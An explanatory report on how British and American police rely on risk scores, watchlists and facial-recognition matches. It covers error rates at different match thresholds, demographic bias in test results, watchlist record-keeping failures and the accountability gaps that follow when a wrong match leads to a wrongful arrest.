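# Police reliance on risk scores, watchlists and facial-recognition matches: errors, over-reliance and who answers for them

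## What the tools produce and which police decisions they feed

Police forces in many countries use software to help them decide whom to stop, arrest or protect. Some tools score people for the risk that they will offend or come to harm. Others detect people and vehicles on a watchlist, or compare one face with millions of stored ones. Official guidance usually describes the results as advice for an officer to weigh, but officers sometimes act on them as if they were conclusive. When a result is wrong, the harm falls on whoever the software picked out, and it can be hard to identify anyone who is accountable.

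An invented case illustrates how many people handle one result. Someone breaks into a phone shop in Leeds at nine in the evening. Detective Constable Amara Reid sends a still of the burglar from the shop's camera to Tom Hale, a civilian trained in facial-recognition searches. Hale submits the still as the probe image (the picture of the unknown person), and the software returns a list of candidates whose stored photographs resemble it. Hale compares them by eye and picks the fourth, Daniel Marsh of Hull, whose custody photograph is six years old. He sends Reid the name as a possible match. Reid compares the two pictures, agrees, and asks the police in Hull to arrest Marsh. Constable Joan Pike arrests him at his front door the next morning, and Sergeant Colin Webb, the custody officer, authorises his detention. Marsh was working a late shift in Hull when the burglar broke in. A call to his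 employer would have established this, but none of the four people handling the match made one.

### Scores, hits and matches

A risk score is a number or grade for a person's chance of offending, reoffending or being harmed. It may come from a questionnaire, a formula or a trained model. Durham Constabulary in north-east England used a model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to sort people in custody into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending within two years. Such a score describes a group of similar people. If 30 of every 100 past arrestees with the same record reoffended, each new arrestee with that record gets a score of 30 percent, which doesn't help an officer tell which of them will reoffend. The score also leaves out any information the tool did not collect, and it has no bearing on whether the person committed a particular offence.

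A watchlist hit is an alert that a passing face or number plate probably matches an entry on a list of people or vehicles the police want to find. The hit is useful only if the person on camera is the person on the list and that person belongs on the list. The camera and software can help establish only the first of these. The people who keep the list have to make sure that warrants are still in force and that each photograph is attached to the right name. Even a correct number plate match doesn't show who is driving the car.

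Facial recognition estimates how similar two faces are, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. Neither the similarity score behind a "match" nor a face's place on the candidate list is the probability that both pictures show the same person. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that South Wales Police paid damages to a man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he came 32nd on the candidate list.

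Published accuracy figures should be read with the same care. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the national search software gives a success rate of over 99 percent, but only for searches in which the right person is in the database. If the Leeds burglar has never been arrested, the burglar is not in the database and the 99 percent figure does not apply to Hale's search.

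### Three uses of facial recognition, and their scale

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) distinguishes three uses of facial recognition. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to approach anyone the system flags. Retrospective facial recognition, the kind that Hale ran, compares a stored image of an unknown person with a database of known faces. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone on the street with a phone app and checks the picture against custody images on the spot. At the time of the consultation, ten forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition and two had used the phone app. *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide, states that every force in England and Wales uses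 retrospective searches.

The retrospective searches go to the Police National Database, an intelligence system that all UK forces share. The Home Office says forces run around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people detained at a station. Wilding counts 3,360 searches in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, after a software upgrade. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) now gives more than 300,000 a year. Some forces search far more than others. In 2023–24 the Metropolitan Police in London ran 31,078 searches, Greater Manchester 5,290, and Police Scotland, which covers a whole country, 3,813, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025).

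The number of arrests that result is much less clear. According to Biometric Update, the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that forces generally could not show that retrospective searches had improved their performance. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports partial figures from a freedom of information request. In the year to March 2025, the Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and put a name to 10,431 of them, about a fifth of those (2,126) with facial recognition. Mike Neville, who made the request, is not neutral: he founded the force's unit of officers with exceptional memory for faces and thinks the money should go to staff. The figures do not show how many of the identifications were correct.

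Live facial recognition scans very large numbers of faces and produces few arrests. British forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Wilding. The Metropolitan Police recorded 962 arrests from live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces over a year and made 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, or roughly one for every 15,600 faces. These arrest counts are also unreliable. Suffolk's police reported four arrests across three operations, but at least two did not result from a match, because they came during a deployment in which the system raised no alert. The government keeps no central record of arrests from live use, as Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails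 and oversight* notes. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) reports that the government plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

### The legal standards that an output has to meet

An officer needs a legal ground to act on any of these outputs. In the United States the two main standards come from the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. A brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, which the Supreme Court tied in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) to specific facts that the officer can put into words. An arrest requires the higher standard of probable cause, which means reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that the suspect has committed an offence.

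In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 uses the phrase "reasonable grounds" for suspicion in both searches and arrests without a warrant. An officer must have such grounds to suspect that a search will turn up stolen or prohibited articles, or to suspect the person being arrested of an offence. The officer must also reasonably believe that the arrest is necessary, for instance to allow a prompt investigation. Suspicion is a low bar. In *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam* (1970), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for a number of Commonwealth countries, described it as a state of conjecture where proof is still lacking, and accepted that it can rest on material that would be inadmissible as evidence.

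Courts have declined to turn these standards into numbers. The Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause cannot be reduced to a percentage. So no similarity score or risk grade corresponds to the legal threshold, and somebody has to judge what the output adds to everything else the police know.

American and English law differ over whose suspicion counts. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an American officer may stop a person on the strength of another department's wanted notice if that department had reasonable suspicion. In English law, the arresting officer must personally hold the suspicion. The House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1996) that this officer may rely on what colleagues report, but that a bare instruction to arrest is not enough. In the invented case, a court would therefore ask what Constable Pike knew on the doorstep. A short briefing might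 well satisfy the court, which is one reason a weak match can lead to a lawful arrest of the wrong man.

Risk scores fit these standards badly. Suspicion concerns a particular offence or an item someone is carrying, while a score concerns what a person might do or suffer later. Under the English code of practice on stop and search, officers also may not use a known previous conviction as the reason for a search unless they have specific information or intelligence. A score based largely on past convictions is open to the same objection. In practice, police use scores for other decisions, such as whether to release a suspect, whether to offer a programme in place of prosecution, and how much protection to give a victim.

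### A lead and not evidence

Because the threshold for arrest is low, police policy adds the rule that a face match is a lead. The Home Office describes results from the national database as "not evidential" and as intelligence that investigators must back up with further lines of enquiry before they act. American police agencies commonly print a warning on the search report that the result is an investigative lead and is not probable cause.

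The rule requires both visual review and corroboration. In a visual review, a trained operator and then an investigator compare the pictures. Corroboration is evidence that links the person to the offence and does not derive from the match, such as a fingerprint, a phone record or stolen goods in a flat. Visual review can weed out bad candidates, but it cannot corroborate a match, because the reviewer is comparing the same two faces that the software has already picked out as alike. A search through 19 million photographs is also likely to turn up a stranger who looks very much like the suspect. Hale and Reid both carried out a visual review, but neither looked for corroboration.

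A facial-recognition match does not meet the legal requirements for identification evidence. Roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's account of the inspectorate's findings. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial-recognition training in the past year. Those 779 were only 13 percent of eligible users, so the true share may be higher or lower.

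HMICFRS's announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, places the problem mainly among less experienced investigators, some of whom did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update adds that these investigators are also more likely to request a search. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. But forces keep such limited records of outcomes that this finding is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

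### Agreement, over-reliance and accountability

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists have documented it in aviation, medicine and public administration. The European Union's AI Act mentions it in its rules on human oversight. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias.

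Officers' rate of agreement with the tool is weak evidence of the bias on its own. Two officers could each review 100 matches, 90 of them correct, and each accept 90. The first rejects the ten wrong matches, while the second accepts all ten and rejects ten correct ones. Both agree with the software 90 percent of the time, but only the second makes mistakes.

Over-reliance is the narrower failing of following a wrong output when the available evidence should have shown that it was wrong. If no one could have found contrary evidence for four of the second officer's ten wrong matches, those four are errors of the tool and the other six are over-reliance. Marsh's arrest counts as over-reliance because police could have checked the shift record with one phone call.

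Counting cases of over-reliance requires knowing the right answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions under human oversight the right answer is difficult or impossible to establish. An alibi or another arrest often eventually shows whether a face match was right, but it may never become clear whether a risk score was. If police protect a woman whom the tool graded as high risk and nobody attacks her, the protection may have worked or the grade may have been wrong.

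Accountability also needs a definition, because in ordinary use it can mean little more than good conduct. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it more strictly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship in which someone has a duty to explain and justify what they did, some body can question them and pass judgement, and they may face a consequence.

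An accountability gap exists when a wrong output causes harm but nobody has to explain the error, nobody judges it and no consequence follows. The gap can also be partial. The police may never tell Marsh that his name came from a face search, so he does not know what to complain about. They may explain the error fully in a letter that no outside body examines. Or a reviewing body may find fault but have no power to act on it.

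The invented case could produce a full gap even though nobody in it lies. Hale can say that he only offered a possible match. Reid can say that a trained operator picked the face, Pike that she acted on another force's request, and Webb that the arresting officer gave him grounds. The software company can say that its product only ranks pictures. Theories of responsibility disagree about how to divide blame along such a chain, but on Bovens's definition the first and simpler question is whether any of these people has to give that answer to somebody who can reject it.

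### How advice comes to settle a case

An advisory output can end up deciding a case without anyone having intended it, and it tends to happen in one of four ways.

Sometimes the output is a default that takes effort to override. For example, a system fills in "medium risk" on a form. The officer can accept the grade with one click, but changing it means entering reasons and perhaps finding a supervisor. Overriding is also riskier for the officer, because if things go wrong, the file shows a decision under the officer's name, whereas an accepted grade looks routine.

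A protocol may also require specific steps for a given score. In much of England, officers who grade a domestic abuse case as high risk refer it to a conference of local agencies, which draws up a plan to protect the victim. In a case with a lower grade, the victim may get only advice and a phone number. The officer still makes the formal decision, but the grade produced by the form largely determines it.

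Time pressure is most obvious with live facial recognition. The flagged person is walking away, and the officer has seconds to compare a face in a crowd with a photograph on a handset. Checking whether the watchlist entry is up to date would take longer. Retrospective searches allow days, so an officer who skips the checks after one has much less excuse.

The last way the output affects police decisions is through later decision-makers who treat it as already checked. In the invented case, some of the doubt is lost at each handover. Hale reports a "possible match", Reid treats that person as a suspect, and the request that reaches Hull contains only a name and an address. Something similar happens in real cases that involve more than one force. Hampshire officers arrested the software engineer Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 for a burglary that Thames Valley Police were investigating, and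 he is now claiming damages from both forces.

Wilding found that forces had lobbied to keep searching the national database at settings they knew produced more false matches for women and people of colour, arguing that human operators would make the final decision about any arrest. The people who configure the search therefore count on officers to catch its mistakes, while those officers may assume that someone earlier in the process has already caught them.

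## Deciding who goes on a watchlist and keeping the list correct

An officer has no time to check a watchlist entry during a live alert, so someone has to decide beforehand who belongs on the list. This includes setting criteria, finding a photograph, approving the entry, scheduling its removal and giving the person a way to challenge it.

### Whom to list

A force can limit its watchlist criteria to facts officers can check, such as a warrant or a court order, or write them more broadly to include anyone officers would find it useful to locate. South Wales Police took the broad approach in its early live deployments. Its policy covered suspects, wanted people and "other persons where intelligence is required". In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that last category too uncertain and subjective.

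The Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy is much more specific. The High Court upheld it in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), and the judgment quotes the criteria at length. The policy allows the force to use the cameras for only three purposes, and who can go on a list depends on the purpose.

The first purpose is policing a crime hotspot. The force divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the pace at which that rate is rising, puts it in the top quarter for the local command area. A senior officer, called the authorising officer, approves the main types of offence for that hotspot. The watchlist may then include:

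- people whom the local command reasonably suspects of a recordable offence (broadly, one that can carry a prison sentence) of an approved type;
- people whom the force suspects of a serious crime of any type;
- people wanted by the courts;
- people under a court order, if breaching it could lead to arrest and the order relates to an approved type of offence;
- offenders under the joint supervision of police, probation and prisons for the protection of the public.

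At a hotspot for missing people, the list contains every missing person the force is looking for.

For security operations at major events or critical infrastructure, such as the Notting Hill Carnival or Heathrow Airport, the criteria also cover anyone with a conviction or caution under the terrorism acts, even if they are not currently suspected of anything. The remaining purpose is to find a particular person who, according to specific intelligence, is at the location. That person may be a suspect in a serious crime or the victim of one, or may be missing or vulnerable.

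These criteria are objective in form, but two of them can be applied broadly. The approved offences come from a list of eleven broad families that includes theft, so a hotspot list can include suspected shoplifters. For a serious crime that has already happened, the hotspot rule requires only that the force suspects the person; it requires "reasonable grounds" only for serious crimes in progress or about to happen. A defence lawyer should therefore ask what the suspicion was based on.

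The College of Policing's national guidance for forces in England and Wales, *Watchlist* (2022), also allows them to list witnesses and close associates of wanted people. It gives the example of a knife attack where the only footage shows the onlookers' faces and not the attackers'. A camera might be the only practical way to find those onlookers, but they are not suspects and may have chosen not to come forward. The College treats such entries as exceptional and requires written reasons. It also suggests partitioning the list, so that an officer who gets an alert knows the person is a witness.

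Longer lists also produce more false alerts, because the software compares each passing face with more photographs. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's software, a watchlist of 1,000 people produced alerts for about one in 60,000 passers-by who were not on it, and a list of 10,000 produced them for about one in 6,000. A force that adds thousands of low-priority names to find a few more people will therefore also stop more people who are not on the list.

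### Where the photograph comes from

Under the College's guidance, police must hold the image lawfully, record its source and take all reasonable steps to ensure that it shows the right person and is the most suitable one they have. Custody photographs usually meet these conditions best, because officers take them in a controlled setting and know who they have detained. British Transport Police, which covers the railways, uses photographs from its own custody system or the Police National Database, according to the force's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026).

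Police can also use a picture from a relative, an employer, another public body or the internet. For a missing teenager whom police have never arrested, this may be the only option. But a picture from a social media account may show someone other than the account holder, and people who share photographs with friends don't expect police to load the pictures into a camera system. The College of Policing requires the authorising officer's approval for any image from outside the police. British Transport Police's *LFR Appropriate Policy Document* (2026) allows such images only in exceptional cases and with high-level authorisation.

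Custody photographs can be poor too. Scotland's biometrics commissioner found that a "sizeable proportion" of those taken there between 2019 and 2024 were unsuitable for face searching (Jacques, 2025, *Poor quality custody photos could lead to crimes not being detected*). Faces also change with age, and the College tells forces to consider this before using an old picture.

### Why police keep photographs of people they never charged

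In a retrospective search, the collection of custody photographs serves as the watchlist, and the only criterion for inclusion is a past arrest. According to Jacques, forces across the UK upload a photograph of everyone they arrest to the national database. Alvi Choudhury's photograph was in it because of an arrest in 2021 that led to no charge.

Police treat DNA and fingerprints differently from photographs, which Gould, in *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See*, traces to the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and argues for deletion, but his summary of the rules follows the Home Office's. If police arrest someone for a minor offence and no conviction follows, they must destroy the DNA profile and fingerprints. If they charge someone with a serious offence and the case fails, police may keep both for three years, or five with a judge's permission. Parliament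 set no such limits for photographs. Gould argues that people at the time thought of a photograph as a record to look at, not something a machine could search. Police became able to search the national database by face in 2013, a year after the Act.

In *RMC and FJ* (2012), the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police had acted unlawfully by keeping custody photographs of people without convictions on much the same terms as those of convicted people. The judges gave the force a reasonable period to change its policy, and said they meant months, not years. The UK government published its national response, the *Custody Image Review* (2017), almost five years later.

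Since the review, a person without a conviction has been able to ask the arresting force to delete their photograph once the case is over. The force can keep the photograph if the person never asks. If they do ask, the force must presume in favour of deletion but can refuse for exceptional reasons, such as when the arrest was for a sexual offence or concerned terrorism or organised crime.

Ministers defended this arrangement on grounds of cost. In 2018 the Home Office minister Baroness Williams told a parliamentary committee that forces would have to find and delete the images by hand. Police can also argue that an old photograph may solve a later crime, but the same is true of DNA, and Parliament still decided that police should not keep the DNA of most people without a conviction. Deletion on request also depends on people knowing they have this right, and Gould says Choudhury did not know.

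Estimates of how many such photographs police hold differ widely. Gould puts the number of people never charged in the hundreds of thousands. Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*, which covers the annual report of Tony Eastaugh, then biometrics commissioner, puts it in the millions. Neither gives an exact count.

Forces do not always follow the existing rules. According to LBC, the police inspectorate found that facial-recognition searches could still use some images due for deletion. Eastaugh's successor, Webster (2026), asks in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* for Parliament to put the keeping of custody images on a clear statutory footing, and points out that these images also supply the live watchlists. In Scotland the concern extends to people with convictions. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's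 *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* recommends that Police Scotland stop keeping their biometric data indefinitely without periodic review.

### Who approves an entry and how long it stays

A senior officer can approve every name, or approve the criteria and let staff fill the list from police records. If the officer approves each name, somebody can later explain each entry, but with thousands of names and a new list for every deployment, approval would soon become a formality. Under the College's guidance, the authorising officer approves the criteria and decides individually only on the harder cases, such as images from outside the police. Staff must obtain legal and technical advice before asking to list a child under 13 or a person whose disability may affect the face match.

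All these people work for the police. Webster proposes that an independent regulator authorise high-risk uses of biometric technology in advance. A regulator has no stake in the number of arrests, but outside approval takes time, which matters when a child is missing. Police could instead act first and review the decision soon afterwards. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document*, which covers retrospective searches, allows this for temporary image libraries, the collections that officers assemble for a single investigation. A superintendent normally has to approve them. In an emergency an inspector can do so verbally, but a superintendent must then decide whether the library stays in use.

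Police can let watchlist entries expire automatically, keep them until somebody reviews them, or keep them indefinitely. With automatic expiry, an officer has to justify keeping each entry, but a dangerous person may drop off the list because somebody forgot to renew the entry. Keeping entries until review avoids that risk, but a person stays listed when the review is overdue. Keeping entries indefinitely takes the least work but leaves the most outdated entries on the list.

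The Metropolitan Police deletes each live watchlist as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours at most. The College tells forces to load a list no more than 24 hours before a deployment starts and to review it every time. If a court withdrew a warrant last week, the person's name should therefore not be on this week's list. But if nobody has updated the warrant record, the new list will still include the name.

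Temporary libraries last for an initial 31 days and are then reviewed at least every six months. The permanent library of custody photographs, which contains far more people, needs only one approval, when the force adopts the policy. The permanent library therefore gets less individual scrutiny than one built for a single case, even though officers use it most widely.

Recent audits of live watchlists were fairly positive. In *Facial recognition in policing*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, summarises five of its audits. Forces were generally careful not to use more data than they needed in live deployments, but their compliance was inconsistent and significant improvements were still necessary. The regulator had yet to audit the Metropolitan Police, which has used the technology longer than most forces.

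### Finding out and getting removed

Police rarely tell people that they are on a watchlist. A suspect who knew might flee, but the case for secrecy is much weaker for a witness or someone whose case ended years ago. Secrecy also makes errors last longer, because the person listed is often the only one who would notice them. The Metropolitan Police announces most live facial-recognition deployments online and puts up signs near the cameras, so passers-by can learn that a search is under way, but not whether they are on the list.

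In the UK, anyone can ask a police force for the personal data it holds about them. The force can withhold information if releasing it would prejudice an investigation, so a reply that mentions no watchlist entry doesn't prove that there isn't one. A person who finds a mistake can ask the force to correct or delete the data, and can complain to the data regulator if it refuses.

Removing a custody photograph is simpler. Gould advises people to email the force that arrested them, giving their name, address and date of birth, the date of the photograph, the alleged offence and the outcome. If Daniel Marsh's arrest six years earlier had ended without a charge, he could have applied this way, and Hale's search might never have returned his face.

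Some people have no practical way to apply. The Metropolitan Police's retrospective policy provides for a cache of faces from unsolved crimes, which the software would search again as new photographs arrive. The people in it are unidentified, so the force cannot notify them.

### What auditors found in gang lists

Auditors have documented bad record-keeping most fully in lists of suspected gang members. Officers often add people to these lists based on their associates or where they spend time, and gang membership is harder to verify than a warrant.

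The Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots and graded the people on it red, amber or green by their risk of violence. Amnesty International reported in *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) that the Matrix held 3,806 people in October 2017 and that 78 percent of them were Black. In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office issued an enforcement notice for serious breaches of data protection law. It found that the Matrix did not clearly separate victims of gang crime from perpetrators. The force had also shared the data with other bodies without distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people who had been removed from the Matrix and continued to monitor them.

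The regulator gave the force six months to comply with the notice. In 2022 the force settled a legal challenge by accepting that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully and agreeing to remove more than 1,000 low-risk people. It withdrew the Matrix in February 2024, more than five years after the notice.

CalGang, a database shared by police agencies across California, listed more than 150,000 people when the California State Auditor examined it in 2016. Auditors checked the evidence for 100 people entered by four agencies. The agencies could not justify listing 13 of them. Officers had recorded 563 reasons for listing the 100 people, and 131 of those reasons, or 23 percent, lacked adequate support.

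The auditors also searched the whole database for impossible records. They found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police added them. For 28 of these, the recorded reason was that they had admitted to being gang members. Entries were supposed to expire after five years unless police added new information, but more than 600 had later deletion dates, many of them over a century away. California law also required police to notify children and their parents before listing a child. Two of the agencies failed to do this properly in more than 70 percent of the 129 cases auditors checked.

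Chicago police recorded gang membership on arrest cards and in several other systems, and kept no single list that anyone could correct. The city's Office of Inspector General reported in 2019 that the cards alone covered more than 134,000 people, about 95 percent of them Black or Latino. For more than 15,000 people, the cards listed no gang affiliation or reason. People had no formal way to contest a designation or have it removed. Outside agencies had searched the records over a million times in ten years, including about 32,000 searches by immigration authorities.

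The auditors found that police often could not show why someone was listed, which leaves the person nothing specific to rebut and a supervisor nothing to review. None of these findings shows what share of people were wrongly listed, because a person whose entry lacks evidence may still belong to a gang. The Californian figure of 13 percent also can't be applied to the whole state, since the sample came from only four agencies.

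### How an error outlives its correction

In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form asked which watchlists she should *not* go on, but the agent ticked the boxes the wrong way round, and the government put her on the no-fly list by mistake. In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed her in front of her teenage daughter and held her for about two hours.

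Officials took her off the no-fly list almost at once, and she flew to Malaysia the next day. But later that month the State Department revoked her student visa, and she could not return to finish her studies in person. She filed a complaint through the government's procedure and about a year later received a letter that did not say whether she had been on any list. She sued in 2006. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013.

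In January 2014, more than nine years after the agent filled in the form, Judge William Alsup ruled for her in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*. He ordered the government, which had conceded that she was not a threat, to trace the mistaken designation through all its watchlists and records and correct or remove it. He was concerned that false information could spread through linked databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away". Some of the reasons for the visa decisions remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the form contributed to them.

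Errors spread easily from one agency's watchlist to another's. An agency may copy an entry and never learn that the source agency later corrected it. A third agency that checks both records may then mistake the uncorrected copy for independent evidence.

In 2017, immigration agents raided Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez's home in Chicago after police records had listed him as a gang member. The records linked him to two rival gangs. He sued, and had spent months in immigration detention by the time the police acknowledged in a settlement that they could not verify his gang membership.

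Copies can also leak outside the police. In 2017 an employee of Newham council in east London emailed an unredacted extract from the Gangs Matrix, covering 203 people, to 44 recipients. Rival gang members later obtained photographs of it through Snapchat. Some people on the list became victims of violence that year, though the data regulator could not establish that the leak was the cause.

Agencies can avoid stale copies by checking the original record each time they need it. This requires a reliable connection and permission to see the other agency's data. Where that is impractical, each copy should show its source and an expiry date, and the agency that made the entry should record who received a copy so that it can send them corrections. The same precautions matter for vehicles, since police may stop an owner whose recovered car is still listed as stolen.

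### Signs of a badly kept list

A supervisor or oversight board can test a list without examining every entry. These signs justify a closer look:

- **Entries without a reason.** Take a random sample and ask for the document behind each entry. "Known to police" is not a reason that anyone can check.
- **No expiry dates.** Dates far beyond the permitted period are just as bad, because they suggest that staff have entered a date only to satisfy the software.
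- **Few removals.** Compare the year's removals with the number of withdrawn warrants, acquittals and deaths among the people listed. If a list of 5,000 loses ten names in a year, probably nobody is reviewing it.
- **Impossible or abusive entries.** Chicago's inspector general found insults such as "scum bag" in the field for a person's occupation. No supervisor who read those records should have let them stand.
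- **Mixed categories.** If victims, witnesses and suspects appear under one heading, an officer in the street cannot tell how to approach them.
- **No register of copies.** Ask who received the list over the past year and how they learn of a correction.
- **No successful challenges.** This may mean that the entries are correct, but it is also what one would expect if people don't know they are listed.

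## Setting the match threshold and working out what a match is worth

Even when a watchlist has no errors, police can identify the wrong person because the software can score two different people as alike. How often this happens depends heavily on the threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the people police are looking for. Police chiefs choose the threshold for the national database, so it is a policy decision that someone should be able to justify.

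### How a face search works

The software first finds the face in a picture, locates the eyes, and straightens and crops the image. A neural network then turns the face into a template, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of known people until pictures of the same person tend to give similar numbers and pictures of different people do not. Most of the numbers don't correspond to a feature a person could name, such as the width of a nose.

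The software compares two faces by comparing their templates. Suppose a template had only three numbers, and the burglar's face from the Leeds shop gave (0.6, 0.8, 0). One common method multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. A stored face with the template (0.8, 0.6, 0) then scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, while one with (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48. Real systems use longer templates, and each supplier has its own formula and scale.

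The search repeats this calculation for every stored photograph and sorts the results by score. Police can usually set how many candidates the search returns and the minimum score a photograph needs to make the list.

Without a threshold, the search always returns somebody, because some face in the database must be the most like the probe image. If police have never arrested the Leeds burglar, everyone on Hale's list is the wrong person, but one of them still ranks first simply because the other photographs scored lower.

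Mistakes can also happen before the comparison starts. When the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the national database software, it had to recheck 28 pictures with odd results. In some, the software could not find the eyes, and in others it had picked up a small face in the background and returned the wrong person. An operator should therefore check which face in a crowded still the software searched for.

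### Why a 93 percent match is not a 93 percent chance

Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon after a face search gave a "93%" match. The percentage only expresses the similarity score, but a detective could easily mistake it for the chance of having the right man. Other suppliers use scales that don't look like probabilities. On the French company Idemia's scale, two pictures of the same person can score anywhere from about 4,000 to almost 19,000.

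The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never picked one twin in place of the other, but pictures of the two scored as high against each other as two pictures of the same person usually do. If police had a custody photograph of only one twin, a search for the other could return the wrong twin with a high score.

To turn a score into a probability, an investigator needs to know how often strangers score that high, how many strangers the search covered, and how likely the right person was to be in the database. The software has no information about the last of these. A search for a career burglar and a search for a first offender can return the same score, but the match for the first offender must be wrong because police have no photograph of that person.

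A correct match establishes who is in the picture, but not whether that person committed a crime. Someone recorded on a shop's camera may only have been a customer.

### Testing the software behind the national database

The best evidence on how the threshold affects errors comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the software from the German company Cognitec that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory added photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, to about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people and of men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph it had left out.

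With no threshold, the software did extremely well at finding people who were there. It put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more, and failed to process one picture. But without a threshold, every search for someone who was not there would also return a list of strangers. The laboratory therefore measured both kinds of search at five thresholds. The table gives the results per 1,000 searches of each kind:

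| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | Wrong person returned, when the right one is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

The right-hand column shows the false positive identification rate. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds seven more of every hundred people who are in the database. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds less than one more per hundred, while the false positive rate rises twelvefold.

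The overall rates average over large differences between groups. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for White people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. In 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, about 4 would return at least one wrong candidate if the people were White, 400 if they were Asian and 550 if they were Black.

Almost all the errors for Black people involved women. The error rate was 9.9 percent for Black women, 0.4 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for White women. It was also higher for people in their twenties, at 5.2 percent, than for those over 41, at 0.1 percent.

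Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in error rates between White people and the other two groups, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The test included only 111 Black and 168 White volunteers, and the laboratory searched for the same people repeatedly. The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself. It would therefore be a mistake to tell a court that the software is exactly 137 times more likely to err for a Black person than for a White person, the ratio the two percentages imply.

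Results also differed between groups at the stricter setting of 0.90. The software returned no wrong candidates, but it found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 percent of the White ones and 87 percent of the Black ones. A missed match does little harm to the person in the picture, but it harms the victim of the crime if the police have no other way to find the offender.

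A person wrongly returned as a candidate may become a suspect. The wrong candidate is someone in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the probe image, so who appears on candidate lists depends partly on whose pictures police submit. The laboratory calculated who would be ranked first in mistaken searches at a threshold of 0.70. If police searched for equal numbers from each group, 37 percent of these wrong candidates would be Black women. If the searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, 9 percent would be Black women and 29 percent White men.

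The test figures also allow a rough estimate of how likely a retrospective match is to be right. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80, and the offender is in the database in half of them. The searches return about 495 correct matches and 14 strangers, so 97 percent of the matches are right. If the offender is in the database in only 100 of the 1,000 searches, the searches return 99 correct matches and 24 strangers, so 80 percent of the matches are right. At a threshold of 0.70, the same searches would return about 100 correct matches and 293 strangers, so about a quarter of the matches would be right. This simplified calculation ignores any strangers who appear on a list alongside the right person.

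### The stricter threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the differences between groups in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from the council's documents, that the higher threshold cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent.

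The forces argued that they were losing leads. According to the documents, the change had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a tactic that used to work now gave results "of limited benefit". The argument has some merit, because an operator can reject a wrong candidate in minutes, while a missed match may leave a rapist at large.

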